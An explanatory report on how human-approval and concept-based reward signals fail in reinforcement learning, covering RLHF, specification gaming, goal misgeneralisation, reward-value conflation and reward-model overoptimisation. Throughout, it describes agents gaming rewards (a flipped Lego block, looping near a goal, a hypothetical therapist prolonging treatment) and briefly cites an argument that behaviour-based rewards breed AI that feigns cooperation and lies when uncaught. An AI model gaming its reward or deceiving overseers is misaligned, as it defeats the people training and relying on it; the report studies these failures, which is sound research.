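# Failure modes of human-approval and concept-based reward signals in reinforcement learning

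## Reward signals in reinforcement learning, and two ways people supply them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward, a numerical score. In a board game, the rules supply the reward, which is plus one for a win and minus one for a loss. Most other work, such as summarising a research paper, has no rule that supplies a reward, so designers have turned to two substitutes. One is human approval, where a person judges what the system did and the judgement becomes the reward. The other is a named concept, such as "honest" or "human flourishing". A neural network that has learned to recognise the concept measures how strongly it is present, and that measurement becomes the reward. Both substitutes can fail, and the failures have different causes and remedies.

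### A thermostat that learns

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the approval method, introduces the basic terms with a thermostat learning to hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat is the agent. At each step it reads the state (the current temperature) and takes an action (heater on or off). It then receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". Early in training, the policy is close to random and the temperature swings. Over many attempts, the choices that led to reward become more frequent.

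Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards from now on. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the room is at 65°F, the heater warms it by one degree per step, and γ is 0.9. With the heater on, the first two steps bring the room to 66 and 67°F, and the reward for each is 0. The reward for each later step is 1 if the policy keeps the room in range, so the return is 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. If the heater stays off, the return is 0.

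The value function is the agent's learned estimate of the return from a given state. An accurate value function would assign 8.1 to 65°F, 9 to 66°F and 10 to 67°F, even though none of those temperatures is in the rewarded range. The difference between reward and value matters later in this report because an agent that plans ahead uses its value function before it acts, but receives the reward only afterwards.

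Language-model training mostly improves the policy by a method called the policy gradient. Outputs that earned more than average become more likely, and outputs that earned less become less likely:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

θ is the network's adjustable parameters, and π is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The advantage, A, measures how much better the action did than average. The formula doesn't include the designers' intentions, so if a bad summary scores above average, training makes bad summaries more likely as efficiently as it would good ones.

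Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point with a board game in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025). Training can make a program superhuman at Othello. If the two signs in the reward are swapped, so that losing is rewarded, the same training produces a superhuman player of a different game, in which the aim is to lose. Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook typically gives a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it.

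### Why the reward comes from people

Even a trivial goal is harder to write down than it looks. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm whose designers wanted it to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent earned the reward by flipping the block upside down, which raised that face. A better specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. It is easy to forget one of these conditions even with two blocks, and nobody has a comparable list for a goal like "a faithful summary".

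People can often recognise a good result that they could not have specified. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) builds a research programme on this. A model first learns a reward function from a user's feedback, which sets what to achieve, and a policy trained to maximise that reward then learns how to achieve it. The programme assumes that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from data, much as image classifiers learned to tell cats from dogs without anyone defining the difference. It also assumes that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The paper gives the example of academic research, where writing an excellent paper takes expertise, brilliance and hard work, but peer reviewers routinely assess such papers.

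Leike and colleagues hoped that a correct reward model would remove a whole class of safety problems at once, including agents that resist shutdown or cheat when unsupervised. They support this with a short argument that a suitable reward function exists. If the user would accept at least one course of behaviour, then some function rewards only behaviour the user would accept, and a policy that is optimal for it behaves acceptably. This is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn such a function from a practical number of judgements, or that training will find the optimal policy. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the gaming of learned rewards "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

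### Two signals for one assistant

For an assistant that writes one-page summaries of medical studies for doctors, an approval signal starts with someone's verdict on a summary. A doctor might score each draft, choose the better of two, or press a thumbs-up button. Whoever gives the verdict is the evaluator, and a model can take the person's place. According to Lambert, training commonly uses comparisons, while deployed products often collect thumbs up and down. Training may need far more drafts than any doctor could read, so designers usually train a reward model, a network that predicts the verdict she would have given.

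A concept signal uses a network in place of the doctor's verdict. The designers pick a word, such as "accurate", and find or train a network with a part that responds to accuracy. They run each draft through the network and reward the assistant according to the strength of the response. This is inexpensive and may make the reward less dependent on the doctor's moods and blind spots. But the reward then depends on what the network actually learned to respond to, which may not be accuracy.

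The two approaches overlap. When a language model grades summaries for honesty in place of a human, its grade is an approval signal, but because its instructions name the concept "honesty", the model also functions much like a concept detector.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

The standard way to train a language model on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps. Designers first train a model on example answers until it follows instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the assistant by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that set the pattern, used roughly 10,000 example answers in the first step, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third.

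In the second step an annotator reads two drafts and marks the better one. Some interfaces offer a graded scale (an early one at Anthropic had eight levels), but the designers still reduce the answer to a bare choice before fitting. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its last internal state into a single number r. The Bradley-Terry formula, from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the annotator's choices:

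$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, the model predicts that the annotator is equally likely to pick either one. If response A scores one point higher, the predicted chance that the annotator picks A is about 73%, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. Fitting adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). A pair that the model ranks correctly by two points adds 0.13 to the total loss, while one it ranks wrongly by two points adds 2.13, so most of the learning comes from pairs it ranks wrongly.

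The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. A high score therefore means "better than the alternatives", and Lambert warns that the chosen answer in a comparison is often incorrect, just less bad than the other. The formula also assumes that preferences can be ranked on a single scale. If annotators prefer draft A to B for its clarity, B to C for its detail and C to A for its brevity, no three scores can reproduce their choices. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as the reason for methods that treat preference learning as a game between policies.

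The last step maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here x is the prompt and y the output. The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from π_ref, the model as it was before this step, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty guards against overoptimisation, in which the score goes on rising while the intended quality falls. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution, which makes the penalty's effect easy to work out:

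$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

So the ideal policy reweights the old model's probabilities by score. At β = 1, a one-point lead over another draft multiplies a draft's odds against it by about 2.7. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A draft with zero probability under the old model still has zero probability, whatever its score.

In the standard setup, the assistant's episode, unlike the thermostat's, ends after it answers one prompt and receives one score. Because there is only one reward, the return equals that reward, and designers leave out discounting. In longer conversations and tasks with many steps, an action affects the rewards available later, as it does for the thermostat.

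RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Labs also train models on rewards that a program can verify, such as those for correct answers to mathematics problems, and Lambert reports that many of these runs drop the KL penalty. Labs still use human approval to reward qualities that no program can check, including most of what makes a summary good.

### Wrong reward, or wrong lesson

When a trained agent does something its designers did not want, the cause may be the reward or what the agent learned from it.

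In the first case, specification gaming, the agent earns high reward through unwanted behaviour because the reward itself is wrong for that behaviour. The flipped Lego block is one example. Another is a boat-racing agent that got points for hitting green blocks along the track, and went in circles hitting the same ones instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 such cases by 2020. They note that a stronger learning algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one misses, so a slightly wrong reward can look fine until the agent improves.

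In the second case, goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns an aim that fits every reward it received in training but differs from the intended aim in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, the agent shared its world with an expert bot that knew the order, and it learned to follow the bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It steered skilfully around obstacles while accumulating negative reward, even though it could observe its past reward. Goal misgeneralisation requires the agent to keep its skill in the new situation. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, and they do not count this as goal misgeneralisation because the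 agent had lost its ability as well as its aim.

A practical way to tell the two apart is to check what reward the agent receives when it behaves badly, or would have received if the reward is no longer being computed. The Lego agent was collecting high reward, while the sphere agent was losing points.

These failures therefore need different fixes. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent was rewarded for gathering apples and could pick up shields for protection against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so gathered fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this without changing the reward. More variety of that kind would not have helped with the Lego block, because flipping it brings the same reward in every setting.

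*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that these two faults can occur together, and the research summariser can have both. If the reward model gives extra points for a confident tone, the assistant can raise its score by sounding sure. Even if the reward is faultless, a problem can arise when every paper in training has an honest abstract. Restating the abstract then earns as much reward as reporting what the experiments found, so training doesn't distinguish between the two. They will produce different summaries when the assistant is given a paper whose abstract oversells its results.

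Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design* (2025), ties goal misgeneralisation to the value function. An agent uses its value function to judge a new plan, but that function is only an approximation and is least reliable for plans unlike any the agent has tried. The reward can correct it only after the plan has run, which for some plans is too late. In his example, a person's reward circuitry would respond favourably to an addictive drug, yet many people avoid ever trying it because they foresee the addiction, so the reward never occurs and can't override their learned estimate.

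### What the reward depends on

Byrnes also sorts rewards by their inputs. What he calls a "behaviorist" reward, or more plainly a behaviour-based one, depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. Rewards in his other category, which can be called internals-based, also depend on what happens inside the agent. He counts nearly every reward function in the literature as behaviour-based, with curiosity bonuses among the few exceptions.

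Behaviour-based rewards are limited by the information available to whoever assigns them. A designer may intend to penalise lying, but can only penalise lies that somebody catches, so "negative reward for lying" is in practice "negative reward for getting caught lying". This point is hard to dispute. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes goes much further and argues that such rewards will eventually produce AI that feigns cooperation while it waits for a chance to misbehave. That claim needs more support because it is a prediction about how future agents will generalise.

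Approval of finished text is a behaviour-based signal. A concept signal is also behaviour-based if a separate network scores the summary's honesty from the text alone, but it is internals-based if the detector reads the assistant's own activations while it writes. An internals-based signal could in principle detect a lie that no reader would notice.

The usual detector for that purpose is a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept off a network's internal activations. In the simplest form it computes

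$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where h is the list of activation values at some layer and p is the estimated probability that the concept is present. To build one for truthfulness, a researcher records h while the network processes statements labelled true or false, then fits the weights w and the offset b to separate the two groups. The network itself stays unchanged. In form this is very close to the extra layer of a reward model, which also turns an internal state into one number. A reward model, though, learns from people's preferences and reads its own internal state, while a probe learns from examples of a concept and can read the state of the agent under training.

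Between what people intend and what an agent ends up doing, then, a signal can fail in several places:

- The judgement may not mean what designers take it to mean. A thumbs-up can stand for "good", "better than last time" or "carry on like this".
- The reward model may predict the judgement badly, above all for drafts unlike the ones it learned from.
- The evaluator may have no way to see or check what matters, such as whether the summary's figures match the study's.
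- The evaluator may approve of what is pleasant to read over what is true.
- The agent, or someone else, may influence the evaluator, so that approval rises while the work stays the same.
- The concept label may pick out something else. A detector for "honest" might respond to sober, hedged prose.
- The agent may come to want something other than what the signal rewarded, even if the signal was right throughout training.

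## What human approval measures: reward, progress or advice

A trainer who says "good!" to a learning agent might mean that the agent has reached a state that is good in itself, that the state is promising, or only that the agent chose better than it usually does. Reinforcement learning has a separate quantity for each of these meanings. If an algorithm treats one as another, the agent can learn to avoid the goal that the trainer was trying to teach.

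### Three meanings of "good!"

If the trainer means that the state is good in itself, the feedback is a reward, r. If the trainer means that good things will follow, it is closer to a value, the expected return G from state s under policy π:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G_t \mid s_t = s\big]$$

If the trainer is comparing the action with the alternatives, the feedback is closer to an advantage:

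$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

Q is the expected return from taking action a once, landing in state s′ and following the policy from then on. Subtracting V shows how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour. A star in place of π means the best possible policy, so A* is zero for the best action in any state and negative for every worse one.

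Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, three steps from a goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns anything, and γ is 0.9. Under the best policy, the three quantities come apart:

| Step | Reward | Value of the place reached | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward, from 3 steps away to 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Forward, from 2 steps away to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward, into the goal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
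| Back, from 2 steps away to 3 | 0 | 0.81 | −0.17 |

Only the last step forward earns a reward. The goal has no value in the technical sense, because no reward follows it. The step before the last one earns no reward but leads to the most valuable place in the corridor. No forward step has a positive advantage, since a perfect agent would have taken it anyway.

Advantage also depends on how well the agent currently performs. If the agent steps forward only half the time from two steps away, but always does so elsewhere, its value two steps away drops to about 0.76, and stepping forward from there has an advantage of about 0.14. Once the agent has learned to step forward every time, the same step has an advantage of 0. A trainer whose praise tracks advantage will therefore praise the step less as the agent improves, and eventually stop, even though the step is just as useful.

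### Why the agent never arrives

Now let a trainer supply the feedback, with +1 for each step forward and −0.5 for each step back, and let the algorithm treat those numbers as rewards. Walking to the goal earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Stepping forward and back for ever earns

$$\frac{1 - 0.45}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.89$$

so the agent does better by never arriving. It can do better still by walking up to the last square before the goal and shuffling there, which earns about 3.6. From that square, finishing pays 1 and turning back pays about 2.1.

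The trainer judged every step correctly. Each +1 was feedback on a single step, but the algorithm treated it as reward to accumulate. This is specification gaming, because the agent is collecting the most reward available.

Raising the penalty for a step back to −1 solves this, because the loop then earns only about 0.53 and the agent walks to the goal. If p is the size of the penalty, looping next to the goal beats finishing whenever p is less than γ + γ² − 1. That cutoff is 0.71 when γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.8 it falls to 0.44, so the original −0.5 would have been enough. Whether the trainer's feedback is safe therefore depends on γ, a setting inside the algorithm that the trainer probably never sees.

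### How people actually give feedback

Real trainers do create these loops, and an early system called TAMER avoided them by not looking ahead. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action in each state, spreading every button press over the last few actions to allow for human reaction time. It takes the action with the highest predicted immediate feedback, which amounts to setting γ to 0. In the corridor, such an agent would step forward three times and reach the goal.

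*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) tested an agent that had the same kind of feedback model but did look ahead. Trainers taught a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 steps, using one key for +1 and another for −1. The agent updated its plan about 40 times per step, so poor planning couldn't explain a bad result. Performance was best when the discount factor γ was low and fell sharply as γ approached 1. Of the trainers, 86.6% had created what Knox and Stone call positive circuits, loops whose rewards add up to more than zero. These loops are a good reason to discount future reward more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning, as all earlier projects on learning from human reward had done.

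Perhaps those trainers meant to set up incentives and did it carelessly. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested this in a series of experiments, reported in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. In the first, people trained virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. They saw 24 different dogs make one move each and responded to each on a slider running from a mild electric shock to a few treats. Afterwards they said which sequences of punishment and reward a dog would prefer to nothing. By those answers, 36 of 39 people had set up at least one loop that a dog would gain from repeating. One six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden, gave an average reward of +1.20 on a scale where a biscuit was worth 1.

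Each of the later experiments had 180 people train one of six learning programs over ten simulated days. Four of the programs maximised the feedback, and two treated it as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught every type of program to stay on the path, but only the programs that treated feedback as evidence reliably went on into the house. Teachers whose program exploited the rewards for intermediate steps did not cut those rewards more than other teachers did. In one experiment, teachers gave more of these rewards to the programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting them. All six programs could learn the task from simulated teachers that gave large rewards only for reaching the goal and punished wrong turns.

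Teachers gave less praise as a dog kept succeeding. When a dog performed perfectly for seven days in a row, Ho and colleagues could not distinguish the total reward for the six-step loop from zero, though teachers still rewarded the intermediate steps. The experiments were short online sessions with imaginary animals (and, in one experiment, an imaginary child), but the pattern held across several versions of the task and the feedback scale.

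If feedback tracks advantage, praise should fade as the learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested that idea directly in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They told each participant that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at a task, and showed two rounds of matching behaviour. In the third round every dog behaved in the "alright" way, reaching the goal safely by a roundabout route. Whether participants praised or punished the first step of that round depended on what they had seen before. On a scale from −50 to 50, their feedback averaged +9.8 from those who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen an alright one and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one.

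The middle number does not fit the theory neatly. A dog that repeats its usual behaviour has an advantage of zero, but it received the harshest average response. The difference between that response and the "good" group's was not statistically significant. People may also punish a failure to improve. Still, no fixed reward for that step could produce all three responses.

MacGlashan and colleagues based their algorithm, COACH, on this finding. Its basic update is the policy gradient with the trainer's feedback in place of the advantage, so the policy doesn't change when the trainer gives no feedback. In the corridor, feedback of +1 makes stepping forward more likely, and −0.5 makes stepping back less likely. The agent doesn't add up future praise, so it has no incentive to loop.

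On a wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that the trainer taught by combining simpler skills. TAMER also forgot behaviour it had learned. After many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, a single further reward made the robot drive off, because TAMER treated the smaller amount of reward as a lower score for staying. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm worked, so the trial is weak evidence of how well COACH would work with ordinary users.

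### When a means earns as much as the end

Preference data can similarly fail to distinguish reward from value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice alone doesn't show which is true, and a reward function learned from many such choices may reward the means (vegetables) as though it were the end.

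They call this conflation, and define it as a learned reward r̂ that, apart from its scale and a constant, is a blend of the true reward and the value:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V^*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

Even a small β can do harm, though one might expect it to help by rewarding progress. Their counterexample has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Leaving takes the agent to an instrumental state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the terminal goal. The goal gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state. The measure of success is the average reward per step, and V* counts future rewards relative to the best achievable average.

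With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. The instrumental state has a reward of −1 but is one step from the payoff, so its value is about 97 higher than the common state's. If the learned reward is 95% true reward and 5% value (β = 0.05), staying in the instrumental state earns about 3.9 per step in learned reward, while completing circuits earns about 1.0. The agent therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get. With these numbers, a β of just over 2% is enough to cause this.

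The formal result generalises the example. Fix any minimum degree of conflation, however slight. For large enough M and small enough ε, every policy that maximises the learned reward has a true average of −1. The example has two features that make this possible:

- The states with high reward are hard to revisit.
- Some states with high value but low reward are easy to stay in.

The corridor has much the same shape, since the goal ends the episode while the square beside it is always available.

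Marklund and colleagues also show how ordinary reward learning could produce conflation. Suppose people compare two short clips that start in the same state, and judge each clip by the reward they see plus the value of the state where it ends. The standard method assumes that they count only the reward. With unlimited data on single moves, and comparisons that link all the states, the method learns V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

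Their real example is an agent trained on a learned reward in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its reward model, trained on human therapists' transcripts, counts resisting a compulsion for one minute as progress. A cured patient stops coming, so the system could get more reward by prompting one-minute successes indefinitely than by curing the patient.

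The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact blend. It is important because it shows that a nearly right reward function does not always produce nearly right behaviour.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

The outlook is better if people's choices reflect advantage instead of value. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) compare two clips of an agent that loses one point per step. Both clips last two steps, so both score −2, but in the first the agent heads for the goal and in the second it wastes its moves. Most people would prefer the first. A model based on total reward gives each clip an equal chance of being preferred, while a model based on regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour, predicts the preference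 correctly. Regret is the advantage A* with its sign reversed.

A method that assumes people count reward will then learn A* and use it as a reward. This is harmless if A* is exact, because the best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so an agent that maximises the total takes the best action each time. The agent would lose about 2 points per step by staying in Marklund's instrumental state, whereas a reward equal to the value would have rewarded it for staying.

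The learned advantages are only approximate. Comparisons determine the differences between scores, but not where zero is. This matters when the agent can decide how long a task lasts. Adding 0.5 to the corridor's true advantages makes a step forward worth 0.5 and a step back about 0.3, so the agent can collect reward forever by pacing up and down. Subtracting 0.5 makes the reward for every step negative, and in a task with several exits the agent may rush to the nearest one, even if it is a bad one.

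Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grid worlds, using artificial preferences that followed the regret model. They compared an agent that maximised the learned scores over time with one that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent would do better, because the long-term maximiser kept going when the total was positive and stopped when it was negative. The mistake is therefore often harmless, which may help to explain why standard preference learning works as well as it does. Adding examples of what happens after a task ends, where every further step is worth 0, moved the scores closer to the right zero point but did not fully correct them.

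The distinction between reward and advantage hardly matters for a language model that receives one score for one reply, because the model picks the highest-scoring reply either way. It matters when designers add up the scores over a conversation, because a model that receives a positive score for every turn can raise its total by prolonging the conversation.

### What each remedy asks of the teacher

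One remedy keeps hints about progress but makes it impossible to profit from a loop. In potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, the designer gives each state a number φ, its potential, and adds this bonus to the true reward for moving from s to s′:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

If φ in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, the three forward steps earn bonuses of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, and a step back from two squares away earns −0.7. After discounting, the bonuses total 3.0 both for walking to the goal and for stepping forward and back forever from the start, so only the true reward determines which is better. If φ equals V*, the true reward plus the bonus equals A*, which is why using an exact advantage as a reward is safe.

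This remedy works only if the agent also receives a true reward. If the bonuses were its only feedback, it would have no reason to prefer reaching the goal to moving back and forth. The teacher must also take back the bonus for an advance when the agent retreats, adjusted for discounting, which the teachers in Ho's experiments did not do. Even professional designers seldom take this care. Knox reports in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that 13 of 19 papers on self-driving cars gave rewards as hints, for example for staying near the centre of the lane. None of the eight such papers that he and his colleagues examined in detail used a recognised safe method.

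In myopic learning, as in TAMER, each of the teacher's judgements must already account for an action's later consequences. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that TAMER did badly when the feedback was plain reward. In the corridor, a teacher who says "good!" only at the goal would teach a myopic agent nothing about the first two steps. Knox and Stone add that the teacher has to micromanage, since the agent learns a route but not its purpose. If something blocks the route, the agent needs new lessons.

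Making the task continue after the agent reached the goal allowed it to look ahead. The agent reappeared at the start and could go on earning reward. In such a corridor, walking forward forever earns 10, while hovering near the goal still earns 3.6. Agents with γ at 0.99 learned the grid task well, and there was some evidence that they had learned where the goal was as well as how to get there. The fix worked less well when the agent could update its plans only for nearby states, as is often the case in larger worlds.

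COACH interprets feedback as advantage, which requires the teacher to track the learner's current ability and judge each action against it. People seem able to track ability. In one of Ho's experiments, their ratings of a dog's ability correlated at 0.95 with its true ability, though their ratings of its day-to-day improvement correlated at only 0.44. But many teachers don't judge actions against that ability. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 teachers in their first experiment by style, 16 fell into a cluster that judged the square the dog stepped onto, rewarding any step onto the path even when the dog was walking the wrong way. With such a teacher, COACH would strengthen steps in both directions, and TAMER would have little basis for choosing between them.

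Shah, Halpern and colleagues tried to remove the need to guess which kind of feedback a teacher gives. They changed COACH so that it provably converges whether the teacher gives reward, advantage, or 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one. For the last case, their proof sums approval over an infinite number of steps. If approval stops at the goal, as in the corridor, shuffling under that scheme earns 5.26 and reaching the goal earns 2.71.

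Myopic learning and COACH also limit the agent to what the teacher knows. If the teacher is wrong about which direction the goal is in, the agent will learn to go the wrong way, whereas an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal could discover the mistake. This is a drawback when the teacher is less capable than the agent. But an agent that can't pursue long plans of its own is easier to predict, so some safety proposals deliberately train on approval of single actions.

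## Optimising a learned model of approval too far

Even when designers interpret human feedback correctly, an agent can optimise a reward model's predictions of that feedback too far. In this failure, called overoptimisation, predicted approval keeps rising while the approval people would actually give levels off and then falls.

Suppose the doctor who compares research summaries never misjudges one. In the drafts she sees, the longer summary is usually better because it reports more of the results, so the reward model learns to reward length. Training pushes the assistant towards summaries of three pages, then five, and the scores keep rising, though the doctor would reject these summaries if she read them. In evaluator error, by contrast, the doctor herself would approve of the bad summary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats the two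 as separate sources of failure and measures only overoptimisation of the reward model.

Overoptimisation also differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. As Lambert points out, an overoptimised model really has become better at earning the score, but the score no longer tracks what people want.

### Why a high score is partly error

Write the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the error. An answer can reach the top of a large pile because it is good or because its error is large and positive, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing for error. If V and X are independent, follow normal distributions and average zero, the expected quality of an answer with score u is

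$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

When quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2.

In this simple case, quality still rises with the score, but half as fast. Quality falls only if the errors get worse as the score rises. Gao and colleagues think this happens mainly because optimisation moves the outputs outside the range of the reward model's training data. Within that range, longer answers may always have been better. Five-page summaries lie outside it, but the reward model still scores them higher for their length.

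The effect of optimisation also depends on which outputs the reward model overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a toy model with a handful of possible outputs and two faulty proxies with the same maximum error. One proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at first. As optimisation increases, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then drops to about 0.40. The other proxy overrates a bad output that is already common, so the true reward falls from the start.

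### Gold models and proxies

Measuring overoptimisation directly would take an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher score as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on these comparisons, with sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

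The researchers then optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. Two simple curves fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

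The variable d is the distance from the initial policy. Roughly, a sets the early gains and b sets how quickly they shrink. Both values depend on the method.

The peak of each curve is where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, which gives a peak at

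$$d = e^{a/b - 1}$$

with a height of b times that distance. The gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. This second formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very small distances.

For best-of-n, the distance follows from n alone. Rank all the answers that the policy might give by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Taking the best of n makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. The average logarithm of that factor, over the answers that win, is

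$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This formula is exact if no two answers tie, and an upper bound otherwise. For n = 16 it gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84, so d is about 1.35. With made-up coefficients of a = 1 and b = 0.25, best-of-16 gains 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.0 with about 147 samples. With 10,000 samples it falls to 0.81, so the answers are worse than with best-of-16 despite the extra computation.

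Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing data for n up to 1,000. It then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000, which is good evidence that the curve is more than a convenient fit.

The curves show averages, and results for single prompts are much noisier. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48). Of 100, it scored a sentence about a tornado highest (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). Of 30,000, it scored a description of a pothole highest, and the gold model gave that 0.55, more than it gave the sponge. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment measures how far the proxy's scores drift from the gold model's, which may differ from how far they drift from people's judgements.

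### What moves the peak

Gains eroded more slowly with larger proxies. In reinforcement learning, the same value of *a* worked for proxies of every size, while *b* shrank as the proxies grew. Small changes in *b* matter a great deal because the formula for the peak has *b* in an exponent. If *a* is 1, lowering *b* from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL of about 20 to about 106 and raises the best gain from 1.8 to 3.1. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size.

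More data also helped, though the coefficients did not follow a simple pattern. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training on 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL. The method of optimisation mattered more than the size of the policy. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, so a given KL represents different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

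### Overoptimisation in newer models

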